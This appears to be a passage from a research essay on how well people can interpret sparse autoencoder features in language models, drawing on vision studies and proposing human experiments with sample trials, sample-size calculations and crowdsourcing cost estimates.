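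Predicting what happens when someone changes the feature itself is a different task, and passages should help less with it. Paulo and colleagues studied it with language models. An explainer model saw ten short texts, with the tokens that became more likely in each when the researchers turned a feature up, and wrote a label such as "numbers". The original model then wrote a few words with the feature turned up and a few words without the change. The explainer was Llama 3.1 8B, and the same model's predictions gave the score:

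average log-probability of the label after the altered text − average log-probability of the label after the ordinary text

The score is positive if the altered text makes the label more believable. Labels for SAE features scored higher than labels for random features, and higher than labels shuffled between features. So the effects of many features follow a pattern that can be described in a few words. But the explainer was given the tokens that became more likely, which show that pattern directly, whereas someone reading top-activating passages has to infer it.

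Top-activating passages alone are probably weak evidence about the effects of changing a feature. For example, if a feature activates on step-by-step reasoning, a reader would expect the model to reason differently when someone turns it up. In a small experiment, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* reports that turning up such features barely changed the model's results on the benchmarks tested. Paulo and colleagues also cite earlier work on neurons, where a label's accuracy in predicting activations was a poor guide to its accuracy in predicting the effects of interventions. The uncertain verdict in the table applies only to edits of the text.

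### Larger models

In vision, larger networks were no easier to interpret than smaller ones. Zimmermann and colleagues assumed that each feature corresponds to a single unit, but they note that networks could encode features in other ways.

SAEs are built without that assumption. Researchers can also train a large SAE on a small language model, or a small SAE on a large one. The vision result is about the units a network already has, so it provides little evidence about features from an SAE.

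Changing the kind of unit makes a big difference to labels. These are median detection scores from Paulo and colleagues, who made the neurons sparser by counting only the 32 most active ones at each token:

| Model | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.70 (16,000 features), 0.74 (131,000 features) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.83 (262,000 features) |

Switching from neurons to features raised the score by at least 11 points, while an SAE with eight times as many features added only four more. But in the sensitivity study, features from larger SAEs more often failed to fire on texts that resembled their examples. The two language models in the table are almost the same size, so we can't tell from it whether features from larger models are easier to read. A comparison of language models would have to control for SAE size and quality, and the result might depend on whether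 the test used familiar texts or near misses.

### Confidence

In the forced-choice experiments with photographs, people were right more often when they felt confident. This probably depends a lot on how easy the trial is. When one query clearly fits the examples and the other clearly doesn't, the same impression leads people to the right answer and makes them confident in it. Easy text trials should work the same way, such as when a reader chooses between a sentence about a famous bridge and one about lentils.

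Near misses could break the connection between how clear a pattern seems and how accurate it is. A reader who believes that a feature fires on every "stop" will wrongly accept "please stop shouting" without hesitation. For some features, the most confident answers could be the least accurate. The BERT annotators found patterns even for random directions, which shows how easily text can seem to have a clear pattern.

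The other evidence from text is indirect. Borowski and colleagues found that people differed widely in how intuitive they thought the synthetic images were, and noted a similar result from Hase and Bansal (2020) for explanations of text and tabular models. If readers differ that much in how convincing they find the same explanation, an average confidence rating may depend as much on who is answering as on the feature. Comparing each person's confident answers with their own hesitant ones would reduce this problem.

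Agreement between readers cannot simply replace confidence. Kim and colleagues have three language models label each feature and treat agreement as a sign that the label is reliable. The models may share biases, so Kim and colleagues also check the labels with several prediction tests.

### How well does the rule work?

Two of the nine cases have enough text evidence for some kind of test of the rule. Under the rule, relying on extreme examples should hurt predictions about weaker activations in text as it does in vision. Labels based on top examples did lose more accuracy in the weaker deciles than labels based on the full range. The comparison is fairly good because both kinds of label were tested on the same passages.

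The second case is hand-picking, which had a small effect in vision. That seems to come from how the units behaved, since almost all of them were easy to predict at the extremes. The rule therefore gives no reason to expect a small effect in text, and the wide spread of scores between text features suggests a large one. The evidence here is weaker, because no experiment has asked people to predict activations for both hand-picked and random text features.

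A critic could object that the rule works only because we choose the cause of each finding after seeing the results. For example, a program that compares how similar images look can reproduce much of the pattern in people's scores, so people may have succeeded in the vision experiments by matching pictures. If image perception is the cause of this finding, the most important one, then under the rule we would have reason to doubt that examples help with text at all, yet they clearly do. We could reply that matching is a general way of drawing conclusions and works for passages too, as the trained similarity model on the intruder task suggests, but a rule that lets us reclassify causes to fit the evidence doesn't predict anything.

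The objection is serious, and we can defend the rule only if it makes specific predictions that could turn out wrong. It implies that showing readers the passages with the lowest encoder values will help no more than showing them random inactive text. It also implies that programmers will do better than other readers when both queries are code, but not when only one is. The rule is less useful when a finding has several causes that text changes in opposite directions, as with highlighting and hidden context. Settling those cases requires an experiment with human readers.

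## What experiments on language-model features would settle the question?

Four experiments would settle most of the question. In the first, people would choose between two new passages. In the second, they would do the same when the examples come from a different kind of text. In the third, they would predict which of two one-word edits lowers a feature's activation more. In the fourth, they would work from examples, a written label or both. Researchers have tried parts of these experiments, but nobody seems to have run or preregistered a full version with human participants. Paying readers for their time in the largest experiment would cost roughly $2,200, so money is not the main obstacle.

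| Proposed experiment | Hypothesis | Parallel in vision | Result that would count against transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Choose between two passages | Nine examples help a lot, and accuracy falls for weaker activations | Photographs raised accuracy from about 50% to 92%, and it fell sharply with less extreme queries | Nine examples add less than 10 points on the easiest trials, or accuracy falls by less than 5 points between the top and fifth deciles |
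| B. Examples and queries from different corpora | Examples still help, but less | Synthetic images helped people judge photographs, but less than other photographs did | Examples from another corpus add less than 5 points |
| C. Choose between two edits | Examples help only a little | Photographs raised accuracy from 60% to about 67% | Examples add 20 points or more |
| D. Examples, label or both | Examples help at least as much as a label | A language model scored 66% with top images and 63% with descriptions | A label alone beats examples by 5 points or more |

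The cut-offs are judgement calls, so the experimenter should publish them before collecting data. A result should count against transfer only if its whole 95% confidence interval lies beyond the cut-off.

### What researchers have already tried

A version of experiment D's label condition has already been run. In *SAEExplainer*, people read a feature's label and chose which of two similar texts activated the feature. With labels from the best method, they were right 43.67 times out of 50 on average, or 87%, which is a good score given how similar the texts were. The result doesn't show how well people would do with example passages instead of labels.

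Paulo and Belrose tested passages without labels, but their participants saw no separate reference examples and no near misses. The three annotators in *C²R* studied examples before judging new passages, but most of the new passages were easy to reject.

*Word Equations* (2020), which describes a way to represent words as sums of a few labelled dimensions, is a precedent for combining examples with a label. People saw five words, four of them strongly associated with one dimension, and picked the odd one out, with or without the dimension's label as a hint. One screen showed the hint "ant" above "beetle", "insect", "devote", "bee" and "ants". With hints, people were significantly more accurate on the paper's dimensions than on those from an older method.

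In another paper, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran three large online experiments comparing neurons with learned features in vision models. Chen preregistered many of the tests of scoring data for text features, but they evaluated simple rules and language models, not people.

### Preparing the passages

The experimenter would draw about 130 features at random from the early, middle and late layers of an open model. Late layers matter because many of their features relate to the next word, which the example passages may not show.

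The model should process exactly the text that participants will see. Otherwise the cause of an activation may lie outside the passage, and a participant's wrong answer would be weak evidence about that participant. Some features will stop firing when the passage is only 32 tokens long. The experimenter should report how many, and test a sample of them with longer passages.

Windows should start at random points, so the active token can fall anywhere in the passage. References and queries should come from different documents, and none of these documents should be in the SAE's training data.

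Removing duplicates takes more than one rule. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which trains a model to write feature labels, drops snippets that are identical apart from capital letters and spacing. Rejecting any two passages that share eight words in a row would also catch most near-copies, such as licences that differ only in the company name.

The experiment would also need many strong examples of each feature. Zimmermann and colleagues built several trials per unit, each with its own photographs. They sorted the strongest photographs into nine groups by rank and gave every trial one from each group, so that no trial had better references than another. A text version with ten trials per feature and 20 references per trial would need 200 strong passages. If a feature fires on 0.01% of tokens, it fires about 1,000 times in 10 million tokens, so the 200 passages would be the top fifth of its activations.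 With 100 million tokens, they would be the top 2%.

Experiments should measure the feature's activation on near misses, because a text that looks like a near miss may not be one. For example, one task in *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can do research on SAE features, was to find a feature for Portuguese. The table shows the activation of three candidates on three texts, averaged over the three most active tokens.

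| Text | Expert's choice | Choice of the agent Luna | Choice of the agent Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, about Sunday mornings | 20.96 | 33.83 | 7.04 |
| Portuguese, a restaurant booking | 26.81 | 0.00 | 6.62 |
| English, about the Portuguese language | 33.67 | 3.38 | 0.00 |

The English text is an ideal near miss for Sol's feature, but it activates the expert's feature more than either Portuguese text does. An experimenter who assumed that the English text did not activate the expert's feature would mark correct answers as wrong.

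### Experiment A: two passages

Participants see 0, 1, 9 or 20 reference passages from a feature's top activation decile. They then choose which of two new passages activates the feature more and rate their confidence from 1 to 3. On half the trials, the active tokens in the reference passages are highlighted. The new passages are never highlighted, because that could give away the answer.

The active query comes from the top, fifth or lowest decile. The other query is a random inactive passage on half the trials and a near miss on the rest.

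The following sample trial uses passages from *C²R*, shortened in places. The participant reads that all nine references activate the same feature and that bold type shows where it activates.

1. he was enjoying the other shapes too – the **round** bowl and basket
2. The tube may be cylindrical (or conical) with **circular**, rectangular
3. The **circular** features so obvious on the Moon's surface
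4. cylinder has a **circular** cross section
5. They consist of a **circular** emitter
6. A mosquito bite appears as an itchy **round**, red, or pink skin bump
7. Take the **round** sew-on and glue it on the left side
8. **Round** or rectangular shapes available per design specifications
9. suspend with gold thread from either our **round** hoop

Which of these passages activates the feature more?

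- an outer back with 16 round openings
- The eleventh round of 2020 Monster Energy Super

The passage about openings has an activation of 41.0, compared with 55.5 for the strongest reference. *C²R* gives no value for the racing passage, so an experimenter would have to confirm that its activation is zero before using it as a near miss. A reader who thinks the feature fires on the word "round" would have to guess, while one who has noticed that it fires on descriptions of shape would choose correctly. An easy version of the trial would replace the racing passage with a list of Asian countries, and both readers would choose correctly.

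The highlighting rule can change what readers learn. In the second reference, "cylindrical" has an activation of 16.75 and "circular" has 55.0. Neuronpedia's software marks every token above 30% of the passage's maximum, so it would highlight both words. The 60% rule in *SAEVerbalizer* would highlight only "circular", as in the sample trial. The experimenter should choose one rule in advance and use it throughout.

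A follow-up experiment would add nine inactive references to the nine active ones. These would be random passages, passages with the lowest encoder values, or near misses. Comparing them would test the prediction that near misses help readers and that passages with the lowest encoder values help no more than random ones.

### Experiment B: two corpora

For each feature, the references come from either web pages or computer code, and so do the queries, which gives four combinations. A fifth group of participants sees the same total number of references, drawn from both corpora. Another group sees no references and provides the baseline for each kind of query.

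The feature for viruses and infection in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* would be a good one to test. A participant might study nine web passages about pathogens and then choose between a code comment about a malware scanner and one about a printer driver. Both queries have to come from the same corpus, because if only one were code, participants could choose by style alone.

The vision experiments include no exact counterpart to this one, because the researchers took natural reference images and queries from the same collection. The synthetic images are the closest parallel, since they came from a different source than the queries. A change of source may do more harm with text, judging by how a BERT neuron's apparent meaning varied between corpora.

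The design can test only features that fire often enough in both corpora. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* notes that the choice of corpus determines which features researchers can score, which introduces a small bias. Requiring two corpora makes the bias larger, because it excludes features that fire only in code or only in prose. If half the sampled features are excluded, a good result would apply only to the other half.

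### Experiment C: two edits

Participants study references, then see a new active passage and two edited versions, each with one word changed. They choose the edit that lowers the activation more. The experimenter finds the answer by running the model on all three versions and computing, for each edit,

drop = activation of the original − activation of the edited version

Both activations are measured at the same highlighted token. Pairs with nearly equal drops should be left out, because small differences made some of the vision trials hard to answer.

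The sample trial uses invented passages and the feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The participant first reads nine references:

1. Please don't **stop** reading on my account
2. The rain won't **stop** before Tuesday
3. I don't **stop** at that garage any more
4. My brother won't **stop** talking about the match
5. Fast trains don't **stop** here on Sundays
6. She won't **stop** until the fence is finished
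7. Don't **stop** taking the tablets without advice
8. The dog won't **stop** barking at the postman
9. We don't **stop** for hitchhikers

The new passage is "The bus won't **stop** outside the school". Which change lowers the activation on "stop" more?

- The bus **will** stop outside the school
- The **noise** won't stop outside the school

For this feature, the first edit should lower the activation to zero and the second should barely change it. A participant who looked only at the highlighted words would have no reason to choose one edit over the other.

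Someone might still choose "will" because it reverses the meaning of the sentence. The vision experiment had the same problem, since people were right 60% of the time without references. With text, the solution is to find a second feature that fires on the same word for a different reason, such as one that fires on "stop" in texts about public transport. The passage and the edits can stay the same, but the right answer becomes "noise". If every trial has such a partner, anyone who ignores the references will score 50% across the pair.

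Both edits must come at or before the highlighted token. Models such as GPT-2 and Gemma process text from left to right, so changing a later "school" to "office" cannot affect the activation on "stop". Participants who knew this could rule out a later edit without understanding the feature.

Results should be separated by whether the highlighted word or an earlier word causes the feature to activate. If examples add 20 points in the first case and nothing in the second, an average would hide the second result, which matters most to dashboard readers.

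### Experiment D: examples or a label

One experiment would split people into four groups, which would see nine top-activating passages, a written label, both, or neither. All four groups would answer the same forced-choice trials, half of which would include near misses. In vision, the only comparison of this kind used a language model as the participant, so people's results could differ even for photographs.

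The most interesting trials are those with a wrong label, such as Neuronpedia's label connecting a Dart code feature with web development. *SAEExplainer* reports an activation of 135.54 for a comment that mentions "package:flutter" and 0 for a sentence about buttons in an HTML template. People who saw only the Dart passages might well choose correctly, while people who saw only the label would probably choose the HTML. The choices of people who saw both would show whether readers trust the passages or the label when they conflict.

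Because labels usually come from top examples, the experimenter should include a second set of labels that their writers have checked on edited sentences. Another group should see labels from the wrong features, to measure how well people can do by guessing from the queries.

Experimenters should also record reading time. A label takes a few seconds to read, while nine passages take almost a minute. If the two are equally accurate, the label is the better choice for someone with hundreds of features to inspect.

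### Units and groups for comparison

A high score on SAE features means more if people score lower on units that should have no meaning. Random directions, which gave convincing patterns in the BERT study, are one such comparison. A random direction has some value on every text, so the experimenter should set a threshold that makes it "active" on the same share of tokens as a real feature. Otherwise, a difference in scores might reflect how rare the activations are.

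Results from SAEs trained on networks with random weights should be interpreted differently. People will probably predict many of these features well, because examples do explain a feature that fires on a single word. A high score would show how much of the score on trained models might come from recognising repeated words. To check this, the experimenter should compare features from trained and random networks that have a similar share of their activation on their most common token.

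Some experimenters will want highlighting in the queries too, since readers of dashboards see it. The highlighting must then follow the same pattern in active and inactive passages. Chen shows how much a mismatch can matter. Let d be the largest difference between the two kinds of passage in the probability of any pattern or set of patterns of marks. The best rule that looks only at the marks then has a balanced accuracy of

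½ × (1 + d)

For example, if 70% of active passages but only 30% of inactive ones have at most two marks, d is at least 0.4, and a rule using only the marks can score at least 70%. If the patterns of marks match exactly between the two groups, no such rule can beat 50%. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score from rules that ignore the explanation. For experiment A, it would also be useful to compare against a program that picks the query most similar to the references.

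Each experiment should include general readers and interpretability researchers. It should also compare people who know a subject with people who don't, to test the prediction that programmers have an advantage only when both queries are code.

The vision experiments offer tested rules for excluding careless participants. Zimmermann and colleagues used 40 real trials and five obvious ones per session. They rejected anyone who missed more than one obvious trial, spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions, or chose the same screen position more than 90% of the time. Their limits on total time would need to change, because passages take longer to read than images. Sessions should also be shorter. Participants in Chiaburu and colleagues' study needed 25 minutes on average for just two vision features, although they rated many patches of each image.

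### How many answers?

Suppose people are right 80% of the time with nine references and 85% with twenty. An experimenter who wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs this many independent trials in each condition:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900

A difference between 80% and 90% would need only about 200. Zimmermann and colleagues treated 10 points as the smallest difference that mattered in practice. They calculated that they needed 86 units per network and rounded this to 84 so that the trials would divide evenly among participants.

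Answers about the same feature are not independent, because some features are easier than others. If each feature receives m answers and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 30 answers per feature and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.9, so the experiment needs about 3,500 trials per condition, spread over 117 features.

Testing the same features in both conditions reduces this number, because an easy feature then raises both scores. The saving depends on r, the correlation between a feature's difficulty in one condition and its difficulty in the other. The factor becomes

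(1 − ρ) + m × ρ × (1 − r)

| Design | Answers per feature in each condition | Trials per condition | Features per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different features | 30 | 3,510 | 117 |
| Same features, r = 0.8 | 30 | 1,350 | 45 |
| Same features, r = 0.5 | 30 | 2,160 | 72 |
| Same features, r = 0.5 | 10 | 1,260 | 126 |

The plan in the last row is the safest. In vision, a unit's score on easy queries poorly predicted how far its score would fall on harder ones, so r may be well below 0.8 for some comparisons. Collecting 30 answers per feature is only worthwhile if the experimenter wants a reliable score for each feature. No participant should see a feature twice, since the first trial would teach them about it.

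With 130 features and ten answers per feature for each number of references, experiment A needs 5,200 trials. The same trials can also test the other factors; for example, half would have highlighting and half would have near misses. Testing whether highlighting helps more with near misses than with random passages takes about four times as many trials for an effect of the same size.

At four words a second, an average trial takes about 57 seconds to read, so about 430 people could each do 12 trials in a little over 11 minutes of reading. The total of 82 hours would cost about $1,200 at the $15 an hour that Zimmermann and colleagues aimed to pay. Only 57% of the responses in their study passed every check. If a similar share passed here and the rejected responses were also paid for, the cost would be about $2,200, before fees, instructions and practice.

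Comparing experts with general readers is much harder, because differences between people no longer cancel out. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.05, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 116 people in each group, before allowing for differences between features. Few experimenters could recruit that many interpretability researchers, so a 10-point difference, which takes about 26 people per group, is a more realistic target.

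### Cheaper crowdsourcing

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) made a different kind of human test about 40 times cheaper. The test measures how well a written explanation of a vision neuron fits all its activations, including the weak ones. For an explanation such as "lizard", Mechanical Turk workers select the images that show a lizard from a set of 15. The explanation's score is the correlation between the presence of lizards and the neuron's activation across 50,000 images. Having three people label every image would cost about $600 per explanation.

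A small random sample is cheap but uninformative when the concept is rare. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a lizard, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore choose images that are likely to affect the correlation. A program called SigLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, guesses whether each image shows a lizard. For 80% of the sampling, the probability of choosing an image is proportional to

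|a × c|

where a is the neuron's activation and c is SigLIP's guess, each measured as a distance from its average. The other 20% is random. To correct for the uneven sampling, each answer receives a weight. An image that was 20 times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample counts one twentieth as much. The random part ensures that no image counts more than five times as much as it would in a random sample.

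The second saving comes from pooling the workers' answers with Bayes' rule. In a validation study, workers were wrong about 23% of the time. Suppose 5% of images show the concept. If all three workers say that an image shows it, they are right with 66% probability. If two say yes and one says no, the probability that the image shows it is 15%. A majority vote would treat both images as certain to show the concept. SigLIP's estimate for each image can replace the 5%, so the same votes give a higher probability when that estimate is higher.

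Choosing images this way reduced the number needed by a factor of about 13, and pooling reduced the number of answers needed per image by a factor of about three. A study of 1,000 explanations cost $2,160 instead of about $90,000. The best method's explanations had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the neurons' activations. Oikarinen and colleagues think this method did best because it was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations.

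Pooling readers' answers would be a mistake in experiments A to D, because they measure how often an individual reader is wrong and pooling would hide those errors. If each of three readers is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. Pooling helps estimate an unknown truth, such as whether an image shows a lizard, but in a forced choice the model's activations already supply the right answers. Using a language model's guess as the starting point would be worse, because the model's knowledge would count towards the human score. Pooling does suit the separate question of whether a passage fits a written label.

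The error rate needs to be measured again for text, because passages of code or law could easily produce more errors than photographs of lizards. An earlier version of *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen et al., 2025) put the rate at 13%, using five neurons with clear concepts. The later estimate of 23% came from ten neurons and more images.

Sampling by activation needs a bigger change. Oikarinen and colleagues found that it works fairly well without SigLIP, and best when the probability of choosing an image is proportional to the square of its activation. But a feature's activation is zero on nearly all text passages. If a feature fires in 3% of passages, always at the same strength, and 20% of the sampling is still random, about 141 of 180 chosen passages will be active. The other 39 will be chosen at random from the inactive ones. If one inactive passage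 in a hundred is a near miss, the sample will probably contain no near misses.

A text model would therefore have to find likely near misses, for instance by judging how well each inactive passage fits the label. The model's quality matters, because guided sampling cut the average error in the correlation from 68% to 9% when SigLIP could identify a concept almost perfectly, but hardly changed the error when SigLIP was close to guessing.

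The experimenter can sample active passages, near misses and other inactive passages separately, ask readers whether the feature is active in each one, and weight the results by how common each kind is in ordinary text. Suppose 3% of passages are active, 1% are near misses and 96% are neither, and a reader says yes to 90% of the active passages, 40% of the near misses and 2% of the rest. In 1,000 ordinary passages, the reader would say yes to 27 active passages, four near misses and about 19 others, so about 54% of the yes answers would be correct.
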